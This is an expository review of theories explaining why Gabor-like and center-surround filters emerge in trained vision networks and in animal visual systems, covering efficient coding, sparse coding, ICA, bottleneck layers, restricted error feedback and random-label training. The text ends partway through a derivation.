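# Theories of why Gabor-like and center-surround filters emerge in trained networks

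## The filters and the explanation from efficient coding

An artificial neural network for vision receives an image as a grid of pixel values. Each unit in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels in one patch of the grid, and those weights are the unit's filter. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. When the training images are photographs, many of the filters develop one of two shapes. A Gabor-like filter, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, is striped and oriented, so it responds to an edge or bar at a particular angle. A center-surround filter is roughly round, with weights of opposite sign in its center and surround, and it responds to a spot that differs from its background. Physiologists had found both shapes in animal visual systems decades before they appeared in trained networks.

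Researchers disagree about why the same shapes turn up in both places. One explanation is that the statistics of natural images make these filters an economical way to encode them. Other researchers attribute the shapes to a narrow layer inside the network, the way gradient descent responds to correlations between pixels, the structure of convolution, or the non-Gaussian distribution of the inputs. A filter's appearance has four properties that can occur separately, and some of the confusion comes from treating them as one. A filter has a frequency band, which is the range of stripe spacings it responds to. It may be localized, with its large weights in one small region. It may also have an orientation, and it may have the center-surround shape. For example, a sine wave that covers the whole patch has a narrow band and an orientation but isn't localized. A center-surround filter is localized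 and has a band, but it has no orientation.

### Two shapes in three places

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped envelope:

$$g(x,y)=\exp\left(-\frac{x'^2+\gamma^2 y'^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda}+\phi\right)$$

where $x'=x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$ and $y'=-x\sin\theta+y\cos\theta$. The angle $\theta$ sets the orientation, $\lambda$ the spacing of the stripes, $\sigma$ the size of the envelope and $\gamma$ its elongation. The phase $\phi$ decides whether the middle of the filter is a bar or an edge.

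The usual formula for a center-surround filter is a difference of two Gaussians, a narrow one minus a wide one:

$$d(r)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma_c^2}e^{-r^2/2\sigma_c^2}-\frac{k}{2\pi\sigma_s^2}e^{-r^2/2\sigma_s^2},\qquad \sigma_s>\sigma_c$$

Here $r$ is the distance from the center and $k$ is the strength of the surround. With $k=1$ the weights sum to zero, so a uniform patch produces no response. The formula depends on position only through $r$, so the filter has no preferred angle.

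Ganglion cells in the mammalian retina, whose fibers form the optic nerve, have center-surround receptive fields. A receptive field is the pattern of input to which a unit responds. In a network's first layer, it is the filter itself, but for a nerve cell or a unit in a later layer, researchers have to measure it. On-center cells fire for a bright spot on a darker background, and off-center cells fire for a dark spot on a brighter one. Farther along the pathway, simple cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) have localized, oriented, band-pass receptive fields that a Gabor function describes well. The best-known artificial case is AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet image-classification contest in 2012. A convolutional network applies each filter at every position in the image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels in three color channels. Many are striped,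 at a range of angles and spacings. Others are soft blobs of color, which are the closest that layer comes to center-surround filters.

### What photographs have in common

Any image is a sum of waves with different spatial frequencies (light-dark cycles per unit of distance). In photographs of natural scenes, the power at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$. Coarse variation, such as a bright sky over dark ground, therefore has far more power than fine texture, and neighboring pixels tend to have similar values. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the power spectrum contains the same information as the second-order statistics, which are the variances of pixels and the correlations between pairs of them. These would fully describe the distribution of images if it were Gaussian with zero mean.

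Photographs are far from Gaussian, largely because they contain sharp edges, where waves of many frequencies line up in phase. *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) points out that a photograph is still recognizable after its power spectrum is flattened, but looks like noise without its phase information. Dependencies like this phase alignment, which pairwise correlations do not capture, are called higher-order statistics.

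When a band-pass filter is applied to a photograph, its outputs have heavy tails. Most are near zero, as in areas of sky or wall, but a few are large, as at edges. Excess kurtosis, the fourth moment of a standardized variable minus 3, measures this. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for heavy tails. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2026) tested a flexible family of distributions on satellite, medical and everyday images, using, among other things, the outputs of Gabor filters and AlexNet's first-layer filters. The family fitted each dataset substantially better than a Gaussian.

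### From redundancy to a center-surround filter

The theory of efficient coding goes back to Fred Attneave in 1954 and Horace Barlow in 1961. Simoncelli, in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment*, states it as the hypothesis that early visual processing exists "to produce an efficient representation of the incoming visual signal". In the retina, about $10^8$ photoreceptors have to pass their information through about $10^6$ ganglion cells (Virgili and Marre, 2025, *Retinal processing of natural scenes*). If neighboring fibers mostly repeat each other, they waste the optic nerve's limited capacity. Recoding the signal to remove the repetition lets the same nerve carry more information, and proponents expect natural selection to favor animals that do this.

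Atick and Redlich (1990), in *Towards a Theory of Early Visual Processing*, turned the idea into a calculation, which Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, sets out in its simplest form. Treat the retina as a linear map from photoreceptors to ganglion cells, and assume that every cell has the same filter, only shifted. The filter then has a Fourier transform $K(f)$, and the output at each frequency is the input times $K(f)$. The aim is to make the outputs as nearly independent as possible without losing information. For Gaussian signals this comes down to minimizing

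$$E=\int |K(f)|^2R(f)\,df-\rho\int \log|K(f)|^2\,df$$

where $R(f)$ is the power spectrum of natural images. The first term is the total output power. The second stops the filter from saving power by deleting frequencies, since its cost becomes infinite as $K(f)$ goes to zero, and the constant $\rho$ sets the balance. Setting the derivative to zero gives $|K(f)|=\sqrt{\rho/R(f)}$. With $R(f)$ proportional to $1/f^2$, the best filter simply grows in proportion to $f$.

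The predicted filter's output has equal power at every frequency. This is an example of whitening, a linear transformation that makes outputs uncorrelated and equal in variance. Atick checked the prediction against filters that experimenters had measured in bright light. When multiplied by the $1/f$ amplitude of natural scenes, the measured filters gave a flat line at low frequencies. Beyond a certain frequency, their gain fell, whereas the gain of a pure whitening filter would have kept rising.

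Noise accounts for the turn. Light arrives in photons, and the random variation in their number has a roughly flat spectrum. At high frequencies the image has little power left and the noise has as much as ever, so a filter that keeps growing with $f$ amplifies mostly noise. Once the filter has whitened both, later stages cannot tell signal from noise either. Atick therefore placed a low-pass filter $M(f)$, which includes the blur of the eye's optics, before the whitening step. The combined filter is

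$$K_{\text{total}}(f)=\frac{\sqrt{\rho}\,M(f)}{\sqrt{M(f)^2\,[R(f)+N^2]+N_0^2}}$$

where $N^2$ is the power of the noise in the input and $N_0^2$ that of the noise which the retina adds later. At low frequencies $R(f)$ dominates the denominator and the filter rises with $f$. At high frequencies the curve follows $M(f)$ down. The result is a band-pass filter, which Atick also takes to be the same in every direction. Transformed back from frequencies into space, such a filter is circular. Because it suppresses the lowest frequencies, its weights nearly cancel, so a positive center comes with a negative ring around it.

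The best evidence for the derivation comes from a further prediction. As light dims, the noise grows relative to the signal, so the cutoff should move to lower frequencies until the filter becomes purely low-pass and the surround disappears. Recordings from cats and monkeys show this change. *What Does the Retina Know About Natural Scenes?* (Atick and Redlich, 1992) compares predicted curves for different light levels with measurements of human contrast sensitivity. In the version in Atick's review, the constants are the same at every light level, and the curves follow the data well. However, the curves describe the retina's cells in aggregate, and Atick did not expect a close quantitative match to any single cell.

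The calculation derives only the filter's frequency band. $E$ depends on the magnitude of $K(f)$ but not on its phase, so filters with weights scattered all over the image can reach the same optimum. Atick's choice of phase makes the filter compact, and the assumption of rotational symmetry makes it round. In *Efficient coding of natural images with a population of noisy Linear-Nonlinear neurons*, Karklin and Simoncelli (2011) object that the linear theory shows band-pass filtering to be optimal but does not explain why the retina's receptive fields are circular.

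### Whitening leaves the shape open

The gap is a general one. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the pixels and $W$ a matrix whose rows are filters. $W$ whitens the images if $WCW^T=I$, the identity matrix. Now multiply $W$ by any rotation $Q$. Since $QQ^T=I$,

$$(QW)\,C\,(QW)^T=Q\,(WCW^T)\,Q^T=I$$

and $QW$ whitens the images just as well, although its filters may look nothing like those of $W$.

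Two pixels are enough to see it. Give each a variance of 1 and let their correlation be 0.9. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and after division by $\sqrt2$ they have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. One way to whiten is to rescale each of these to a variance of 1. That is whitening by principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the uncorrelated directions of greatest variance in the data. It gives the filters

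- $(0.51,\ 0.51)$, a sum
- $(2.24,\ -2.24)$, a difference

Another way is to require a symmetric matrix, $W=C^{-1/2}$, which gives

- $(1.94,\ -1.22)$
- $(-1.22,\ 1.94)$

Each of these takes the value of one pixel and subtracts a fraction of its neighbor's value, which makes it a very small center-surround filter. Rotating the first pair of outputs by 45 degrees gives the second pair. Both pairs are perfectly white, and the correlation of 0.9 gives no reason to prefer either one.

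The freedom grows quickly with the number of pixels, and for patches of 12 by 12 pixels a rotation has 10,296 independent angles. Bell and Sejnowski compared several solutions on patches of this size from four photographs of trees, leaves and similar scenes. PCA produced waves that extended over the whole patch, ordered by frequency. The symmetric solution, which they call ZCA, produced center-surround filters with a center one pixel wide. Second-order statistics are therefore compatible with both global waves and tiny round spots, so something other than these statistics must determine the choice between them.

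### Sparse coding and ICA choose a rotation

Photographs are not Gaussian, so some directions in the whitened data have heavier-tailed outputs than others. If photographs were Gaussian, every rotation of the whitened data would give fully independent outputs, and there would be no reason to prefer one. Two methods from the 1990s search for the heavier-tailed directions.

Sparse coding represents each image with few active units from a learned set. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, modeled an image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i$, with a coefficient $a_i$ for the activity of each. They minimized

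$$\sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2+\lambda\sum_i S(a_i/\sigma)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity through a function such as $S(x)=\log(1+x^2)$, which gives one large coefficient a smaller penalty than several coefficients with the same total power. For each image, the algorithm first finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of the two terms, then slightly adjusts the basis functions to reduce the remaining error.

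After training on 16-by-16 patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest, nearly all of the 192 basis functions became localized, oriented and band-pass. Their average bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells in V1, and they were 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 times for the simple cells. The coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7 when the same procedure used random basis functions.

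Olshausen and Field checked whether their algorithm would produce Gabor-like functions from any input. They built artificial images from sparse single pixels, from sparse gratings that covered the whole patch, and from sparse Gabor functions, and each time the algorithm recovered the functions used to build the images. The localization and orientation of the filters learned from photographs therefore came from the photographs. PCA failed a related test, because its components looked the same for photographs as for noise with the same power spectrum and random phases. Strictly, sparse coding is less constrained than a rotation, because its basis functions need not be orthogonal and may outnumber the dimensions of the data.

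The description of a rotation fits independent component analysis (ICA) more exactly. ICA finds the projections of whitened data that are least Gaussian. A mixture of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the original signals. Bell and Sejnowski whitened 17,595 patches with the symmetric solution, then trained a second matrix, close to a pure rotation, to maximize the joint entropy of the outputs after an S-shaped squashing function. That objective penalizes outputs that share information. The resulting filters were localized and mostly oriented. The PCA, symmetric and ICA filters all decorrelate the images, but the mean excess kurtosis of their outputs was 3.74, 4.5 and 10.04, respectively.

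The learned filters' frequency bands are a less reliable result than their orientations. Bell and Sejnowski's filters were concentrated at high frequencies, whereas those in V1 cover a broad range. When Bell and Sejnowski ran the same algorithm on Olshausen's images, which had already been whitened and low-pass filtered, they got basis functions shaped like Gabor patches at several scales. The frequencies of the learned filters therefore depend partly on how the images were preprocessed.

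### Noise and cost as the deciding factors

This success created a puzzle about the retina. Doi and Lewicki observe in *A Theory of Retinal Population Coding* that efficient coding models predict oriented Gabor receptive fields as the optimal code for natural images. This prediction fits V1 but doesn't explain why the retina would use center-surround receptive fields, which are less efficient according to these models.

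Karklin and Simoncelli's answer is that it isn't inferior once the neurons are noisy. They modeled 100 neurons looking at 16-by-16 patches of photographs, which they did not whiten. Each neuron applies a filter to an image with added noise, passes the result through an adjustable nonlinearity and adds more noise to its output. The training maximized

$$I(X;R)-\sum_j\lambda_j\langle r_j\rangle$$

the information that the responses $R$ carry about the images $X$, minus a cost for each neuron's average firing rate. They set the cost so that a neuron fired on average one spike per image. No term asked for round filters, or for localized ones.

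When Karklin and Simoncelli set the noise to levels they considered realistic for the retina, their model's filters became center-surround. There were 41 on-center and 59 off-center neurons, and the on-center filters were larger, as physiologists have also found in the primate retina. When the noise at both stages was very small, the same model produced localized, oriented filters. Karklin and Simoncelli show that in this limit, with as many neurons as pixels, the learning rule reduces to a form of ICA. Under noisy conditions, the low-noise filters transmitted about 10 bits less than the center-surround filters at the same firing rate, or needed about 50% more spikes to transmit the same information.

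Karklin and Simoncelli's result is stronger than Atick's because the filters' round shape comes out of the optimization. However, they do not treat the noiseless case as a prediction about V1, which receives signals that earlier stages have already made noisy and nonlinear. Jack Lindsey and colleagues, who trained image classifiers with a narrow early layer, later tried to reproduce the effect of noise and failed.

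A different proposal explains the filters by what each stage must minimize. Vincent and Baddeley, in *Synaptic energy efficiency in retinal processing*, argue that center-surround filters minimize activity at synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Vincent, Baddeley and colleagues (2005), in *Is the early visual system optimised to be energy efficient?*, extended the account to two stages, with a penalty on synapses in the retina and a penalty on firing in the cortex. The first penalty yields center-surround filters and the second, much like sparse coding, yields Gabor-like ones. But a penalty that favors few strong connections already comes close to specifying a localized filter, and Karklin and Simoncelli object to sparse weights as an additional assumption. The account also needs to explain why the two stages should have different penalties.

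### Classifiers have no such objective

The main objection to efficient coding as an explanation for trained networks is that a classifier is not trained to code images efficiently. AlexNet's training minimized its error in assigning photographs to 1,000 categories. That objective does not reward the network for preserving information about the image or removing redundancy, and it does not penalize units for being active. A classifier ought to discard most of the information in the image. The closest thing to an energy penalty in AlexNet's training was weight decay, a small penalty on the squares of the weights, which favors many small weights over a few large ones. So the efficiency of Gabor-like filters does not by itself explain how a classifier comes to have them. Gradient descent can whiten its inputs to some extent even when the objective does not require it, but whitening does not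 determine the filters' shape.

Virgili and Marre offer what may be the best reply, though their argument is about the retina. If a type of cell serves many tasks, the best code for all of them together may be close to the code that transmits the most information. Efficient coding would then approximate what those tasks require, even though no cell's function is to maximize information. The first layer of a classifier is similar, since its filters serve all 1,000 categories at once. This makes it plausible that efficient filters are good for classification, but it does little to explain why training finds them or whether other filters would work as well.

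Even for the retina, the theory's main application, the evidence is mixed. Pitkow and Meister (2012), in *Decorrelation and efficient coding by retinal ganglion cells*, confirmed that ganglion cells' spike trains are less correlated than the images, but found that this was mostly due to nonlinear processing, chiefly a steep threshold for firing, and less to the center-surround receptive fields. Abbasi-Asl, Pehlevan and colleagues (2016), in *Do retinal ganglion cells project natural scenes to their principal subspace*, recorded from 152 salamander ganglion cells during natural movies and also found reduced correlations, though significant ones remained. These results fit poorly with the view that the surround's purpose is to remove correlations.

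Recent reviews keep the theory but narrow its claims. *The Standard Model of the Retina* (2025) calls efficient coding the dominant normative framework and credits it with explaining lateral inhibition (the suppression of a cell by its neighbors) and the split into on and off pathways. It also notes that redundancy reduction requires only two types of ganglion cell. Virgili and Marre put the number at 32 or more in the mouse. They add that most efficient coding models are linear or nearly so, while the retina's response to natural scenes is strongly nonlinear. For the cortex, *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) repeats the older view that decorrelation handles pairwise redundancy, while the structure of oriented edges requires a sparse code.

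Recent work suggests that this division may be too strict. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (Passi, Robinson and Bonner, 2026) cites an earlier finding that if natural image patches are first multiplied by a Gaussian window, groups of their principal components together span Gabor-like filters resembling those of ICA. Second-order statistics might therefore be enough to produce orientation if something else produces localization. The paper's own network was trained with PCA, one layer at a time and without labels, on 10,000 images. People matched images by the features of its last layer with 87% accuracy, against 68% for an untrained copy. However, the network's spatial filters were fixed wavelets that were already oriented and localized, and it learned only how to mix their outputs.

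## A narrow layer as the cause of center-surround filters

A classifier's objective does not reward efficient coding, so another explanation for its filters is the network's architecture. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, trained image classifiers with a bottleneck, a layer with fewer channels than the layers around it. (A channel is the set of outputs that one filter produces across the image.) Center-surround filters appeared in the narrow layer and oriented ones in the layer after it, the same order as in animals. One network with one objective produced both shapes, whereas Karklin and Simoncelli had needed different noise levels and Vincent and colleagues had needed different penalties.

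### A retina and a cortex in one classifier

Lindsey and colleagues trained a network to classify grayscale versions of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The first part of the network, the "retina", has two convolutional layers. The first layer has 32 channels, and the second, which is the retina's output, has between 1 and 32. The second part, the "cortex", has up to four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two fully connected layers that choose the class. Every convolutional filter covers 9 by 9 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, and a rectifier sets negative outputs to zero. Lindsey and colleagues trained both parts together, and trained each architecture ten times from different random initializations.

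Lindsey and colleagues measured the second layer's receptive fields by giving the trained network a blank image and computing the gradient of a unit's activation with respect to every pixel. The gradient shows which pixels would raise the activation if they became slightly brighter, and which would lower it. For weak noise, this is equivalent to a standard method in physiology, in which experimenters show an animal random flicker and average the images that precede a cell's spikes.

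With 32 channels at the retina's output, the second layer's receptive fields were mostly oriented. With 4, 2 or 1 channels, the second layer's receptive fields were center-surround and the third layer's were mostly oriented. The first layer's receptive fields had no clear structure in either case.

To measure orientation, Lindsey and colleagues found the bar that excited a unit most and compared its effect with that of the best bar at right angles to it. A perfectly round receptive field gives a ratio of 1. In networks with a one-channel retinal output and two convolutional layers in the cortex, the average ratio was

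- 1.56 at the retina's output
- 3.05 in the first layer of the cortex
- 2.57 in the second layer of the cortex
- 1.97 for filters made of random noise

The retinal filters were therefore rounder than expected by chance, though not perfectly round. The ratio does not measure the surround, since a plain blob would also score close to 1. The evidence for the surround comes from the pictures of the receptive fields.

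The oriented units received input mainly from center-surround units lined up along their preferred edge. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed the same wiring for V1.

### Controls

A layer with few channels has few units and few types of filter, because a convolutional channel uses the same filter at every position. To test which limit matters, Lindsey and colleagues let the filters differ between positions. Such a network has too many parameters to train from scratch, so they first trained the 32-channel convolutional version and then replaced its first two layers with a retina whose filters were not shared across positions. Center-surround receptive fields still emerged, and the units formed an on-center cluster and an off-center cluster when grouped by their responses to 10,000 images. The center-surround filters therefore depend on the limited number of units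 rather than the limited number of filter types.

In mammals, signals from the retina pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus whose cells are also center-surround. Lindsey and colleagues imitated the LGN by adding a second narrow layer after the first. Both narrow layers became center-surround, and the wide layer after them became oriented. Adding local normalization, which divides each unit's output by a function of the activity around it, slightly reduced accuracy but did not change the filter shapes. The result did not hold when the model's cortex had no convolutional layers. The retinal receptive fields then varied from one training run to the next and were hard to interpret.

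Lindsey and colleagues also tried to get center-surround filters without a bottleneck, by adding noise to the images and penalizing activity in the retina. The receptive fields stayed oriented at every strength of noise and penalty that still let the network learn its task. This suggests that noise and an activity penalty are not enough to give a classifier center-surround filters. It does not refute Karklin and Simoncelli, who maximized information rather than classification accuracy.

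### A deeper cortex makes the retina more linear

Lindsey and colleagues' second main finding is that, with a narrow retinal output, the retina's responses were more linear when the cortex had more layers. They measured this by fitting a linear model that predicted each retinal unit's response from the pixels, and testing it on new images. In the deepest networks with one retinal channel, the linear model explained about 90% of the variance. A deeper cortex also made it easier to reconstruct the image from the retina's output, and harder to separate the object classes with a linear classifier.

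Lindsey and colleagues interpret this as a competition between two functions of the retina, passing on the image and extracting features that distinguish the classes. The retina has to start extracting those features if few layers follow it, but if many do, it can pass on the image for later layers to process. They suggest that this could explain why the most common ganglion cell in the mouse is a nonlinear detector, thought to warn of predators overhead, while the most common one in primates is nearly linear. They add that large animals have strongly nonlinear cells too, so the comparison is uncertain.

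Lindsey and colleagues tested whether a nearly linear retina does more than copy the image. They replaced the retina of a deep network with its best linear approximation and retrained the cortex. The first layer of the cortex still separated the classes much better than the first layer of a network trained directly on the images. Pictures of the retina's output suggest that whitening is an important part of what the linear filter does.

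Slapik (2025) followed up the finding about depth in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*. Slapik trained ten networks at each depth from two to five layers on color images from CIFAR-10. All were versions of LeNet-5, a small convolutional classifier, with six first-layer filters. First-layer units in the two-layer networks were more selective, responding strongly to a small share of the images, and their activations had higher kurtosis. A linear decoder identified the class better from the first layer of the two-layer networks, while a nonlinear decoder did better from the first layer of the deeper ones.

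This fits the idea of two competing jobs, but it is not evidence about center-surround filters. Slapik's networks had no narrow layer, and the study measured selectivity and decoding, not filter shape. The significance tests also compare the two-layer networks with the deeper ones. Only the two-layer networks had a single convolutional layer, so going from one convolutional layer to more than one may account for much of the effect.

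### Expansion rather than compression

The narrow layer in this network doesn't compress the image, although the analogy with the optic nerve suggests that compression produces center-surround filters. A grayscale CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and each channel also has 1,024 values because the filters move one pixel at a time. A one-channel layer therefore has as many values as the image, and a four-channel layer has four times as many. The layer is narrow only compared with its neighbors, which have 32 channels and so 32,768 values. The eye, by contrast, has far fewer ganglion cells than photoreceptors.

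Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the expansion after the narrow layer is the crucial factor. Their control with two narrow layers supports this, since oriented filters appeared only where the number of channels increased. Oriented filters also failed to appear when the cortex had no convolutional layers. In that network, the retina's output went straight to a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, which is no expansion even from one channel. This result fits their conclusion, but the change also removed the shared filters of a convolutional layer, so it doesn't isolate expansion as the cause. A cleaner test would keep the narrow layer fixed and vary the width of the next one, but Lindsey and colleagues kept the layers of the cortex at 32 channels.

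A layer with one channel might favor a round filter because an oriented one would remove most edges at right angles to its own orientation, and later layers could not recover them. A round filter keeps edges at every angle, and a wider layer can then sort them by orientation. The argument is weaker for four channels, because four oriented filters at different angles could together cover every orientation.

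### A first layer with a single filter

In *LGN-CNN*, Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019) put the narrowest possible layer, a single 7-by-7 filter, in front of an ordinary convolutional classifier. Every image passed through this filter before reaching the next layer, which had 64 filters. The single filter's output was the same size as the image. They trained the network on grayscale photographs from STL-10, another collection with ten classes.

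The filter became center-surround, with a 95% correlation with a Laplacian of Gaussian, a round filter much like the difference of two Gaussians. The training set included randomly rotated copies of each photograph, which might have made the filter round, but the correlation was still 94% without them. When Bertoni and colleagues allowed two filters in the first layer, one became on-center and the other off-center, although two oriented filters would have been possible. A likely reason is that the rectifier removes the negative half of each filter's output, and a pair of filters with opposite signs keeps both halves.

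Bertoni and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If rotating the filter leaves the training loss unchanged and the loss has only one minimum, then rotating the best filter must give the same filter, so it must be round. They proved this for a simplified network with one filter and a rectifier. A deep network's loss can have many minima, including rotated copies of the same oriented filter, so the proof does not apply to it. The proof also does not explain the surround. When they trained a network of the simplified kind, its filter was close to a plain Gaussian.

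In *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*, Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in a deeper network on grayscale CIFAR-10. The single filter, now 11 by 11 pixels, had a 94% correlation with a Laplacian of Gaussian, and most filters in the next layer were Gabor-like. In the same network without the single-filter layer, round and oriented filters appeared together in the first layer. A narrow layer may therefore separate the two shapes into different layers rather than cause a classifier to learn round filters.

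### Color images

In *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), Harris, Mihai and Hare trained the retina-and-cortex network on color images. In *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020), they extended the work to 2,490 networks. To reproduce the earlier results, they had to add weight decay and randomly shift and flip the training images.

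They classified a unit as spatially opponent if some striped patterns raised its response above the level for a black image and others lowered it below that level, and as color opponent if different hues did the same. When the retinal output layer was narrow, almost all of its units were opponent in both senses, while most units in the next layer were not. Untrained networks had no opponent units. Randomly shuffling the color channels of each image removed most of the color opponency but left the spatial opponency.

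This confirms that a narrow layer changes what the network learns, but it is weak evidence about the filters' shape, because oriented filters are spatially opponent too. Harris and colleagues show the four units of one four-channel layer in detail, and three of them look like grayscale edge filters. The fourth looks like a colored center-surround filter, but no striped pattern pushed its response below the baseline. They warn that such pictures are noisy and open to dispute. Even so, these four units are not what one would expect from the results with grayscale networks.

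The effect was also less consistent on other images. On ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, the layers separated only partially, and only in the narrowest networks. These networks reached only 5% to 20% accuracy, so they provide little evidence about networks that have learned their task. On a set of natural scenes, where accuracy reached 80%, the retina's output had many opponent units, but the layers of the cortex differed only when the bottleneck had one channel.

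In their first study, Harris and colleagues also noticed that adding a layer to the model's cortex moved the whole pattern of opponency one layer later. They inferred that a layer's distance from the output matters more than its distance from the input. If so, a layer's width is only part of the explanation.

### Forward or feedback

A narrow layer restricts the signal going forward, but it also restricts the error signal that trains the layers before it. In backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, the error $\delta_l$ at layer $l$ comes from the error at the next layer:

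$$\delta_l=W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}\odot f'$$

Here $W_{l+1}$ is the matrix of the next layer's forward weights, $f'$ is the slope of the activation function and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. So all the error that reaches the first layer of the retina has passed through the few channels of the second.

Hanut and Kadmon (2025) proposed in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback* that this restriction produces center-surround filters. Their training method replaces $W_{l+1}^{T}$ with a product of two learned matrices, $Q_lP_l$. The matrix $P_l$ reduces the error to $r$ numbers and $Q_l$ expands it again, so $r$ limits the error's dimension while the forward path stays wide. During training, $P_l$ adapts to keep the directions in which the error varies most. With $r$ equal to the number of classes, the method matched backpropagation's accuracy on CIFAR-10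 for several kinds of network.

They applied it to a network like that of Lindsey and colleagues, with three convolutional layers in the cortex. In one experiment, every layer had 32 channels, and they limited only the feedback to the retina, testing ranks of 2, 4 and 32 (rank 32 is no restriction). In another, the retina had a four-channel bottleneck, but its layers received their error directly from a layer near the output. Together with ordinary backpropagation, this gives four cases.

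| Forward path | Error reaching the retina | Retinal receptive fields |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Full, by backpropagation | Oriented |
| Narrow | Restricted by the narrow layer | Center-surround |
| Wide | Restricted by a low-rank matrix | Center-surround |
| Narrow | Full, directly from a later layer | Oriented |

If the results in the last two rows hold, a narrow forward path is neither necessary nor sufficient for center-surround filters. The four-channel retina learned oriented filters once its feedback changed, which also makes it less likely that round filters are simply the best way to send an image through a few channels.

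However, the evidence is thin. Hanut and Kadmon trained each model five times, but they support the result only with example receptive fields, not with a measure of roundness like the ratio Lindsey and colleagues used. In the last row, sending the error directly to the retina changes the learning rule as well as the error's dimension, and either change could have made the filters oriented. Four channels may also be a borderline width, since the four-channel color network had edge-like filters. A retina with one channel would be a stronger test, because the argument for a round filter is strongest there.

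Most of the earlier controls restrict both the forward signal and the returning error, so they cannot show which restriction produces center-surround filters. With untied filters or a second narrow layer, the error still returns through a small number of units, and a single-filter first layer receives only one channel of error. Clear center-surround filters did not appear when the cortex had no convolutional layers, even though the error passed through a narrow layer there too, which is hard for the feedback account to explain. Hanut and Kadmon's mathematical theory covers linear networks and does not derive the shape of any filter, so it does not explain why restricted feedback should make filters round.

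Hanut and Kadmon's account is also about trained networks rather than eyes. They point out that there is no evidence of error signals traveling from the cortex or thalamus back to the retina, and they think the retina's receptive fields develop through unsupervised learning. If they are right about what causes center-surround filters in the bottleneck network, the network resembles the visual system for a reason that could not apply to the retina.

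## What gradient descent and convolution produce without meaningful labels

The networks with a narrow layer were all learning to classify images. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, instead gave the training images random labels, which a network can only memorize. The first layer still became sensitive to nearly the same spatial frequencies as with the true labels, which suggests that early filters do not exist because they help with classification. Chowers and Weiss attribute this result to gradient descent acting on the correlations between pixels. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, attribute oriented filters to convolution itself, which would make even natural images unnecessary.

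### The energy profile of a layer

Chowers and Weiss describe a whole layer by how strongly its filters overlap with each principal component of the image patches. If $u_i$ is the $i$-th component and $w_1,\dots,w_K$ are the filters, the energy profile has entries $e_i$ given by

$$e_i^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k^Tu_i)^2$$

The principal components of photographic patches are approximately waves, so the profile shows how sensitive the layer is to each spatial frequency. Random initial filters have a nearly flat profile. After training, the profile peaks at intermediate frequencies and is low at both ends.

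Most of the measurements come from VGG11, a standard convolutional classifier with 3-by-3 filters, which Chowers and Weiss trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). The correlation between profiles was 0.97 to 0.99 for networks with different random seeds, 0.98 when they changed the number of first-layer filters, and 0.80 to 0.92 when they compared VGG11 with ResNet18, a different architecture. The correlation between a trained network's profile and its initial one was close to zero.

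The profiles of networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels correlated at 0.90 on CIFAR-10, 0.91 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on CelebA. No set of filters is especially good for recognizing arbitrary categories, so usefulness for recognition cannot explain the match.

In another test, Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random initial weights and trained only the rest of the network on CIFAR-10. This made less difference in deeper networks, and deep networks performed about as well as they did with a trained first layer. The later layers can evidently compensate for random filters, so minimizing the training loss does not require the usual profile.

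This test is easier to pass with small filters than with large ones. VGG11 has 64 first-layer filters with 27 weights each (3 × 3 pixels in three colors). That many random filters almost certainly span every possible 27-weight filter, so the layer loses little information. AlexNet's 96 filters have 363 weights each, and 96 random ones would miss most of the directions in which a patch can vary, so freezing them might do more harm.

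### Deriving the profile

To explain the profile, Chowers and Weiss analyze a much simpler network. It has one layer of linear filters, averages their outputs over all positions and adds them up to predict a label $y$. The prediction for an image $x$ depends only on its average patch $\bar p(x)$ and the average filter $\bar w$. With a squared-error loss, the gradient for every filter is proportional to

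$$A\bar w-b,\qquad A=\frac1N\sum_x\bar p(x)\bar p(x)^T,\qquad b=\frac1N\sum_x\bar p(x)\,y(x)$$

where $N$ is the number of images. Here $A$ contains the second-order statistics of the average patches, and $b$ measures how the patches correlate with the labels. Suppose that different patches of an image are uncorrelated. Then $A$ has the same principal components as the individual patches, with variances proportional to theirs, which we can call $\lambda_i^2$. If the average filter starts at zero, the steps of gradient descent add up to a geometric series along each component:

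$$u_i^T\bar w(t)\;\propto\;\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t}{\lambda_i^2}\;u_i^Tb$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ the number of steps.

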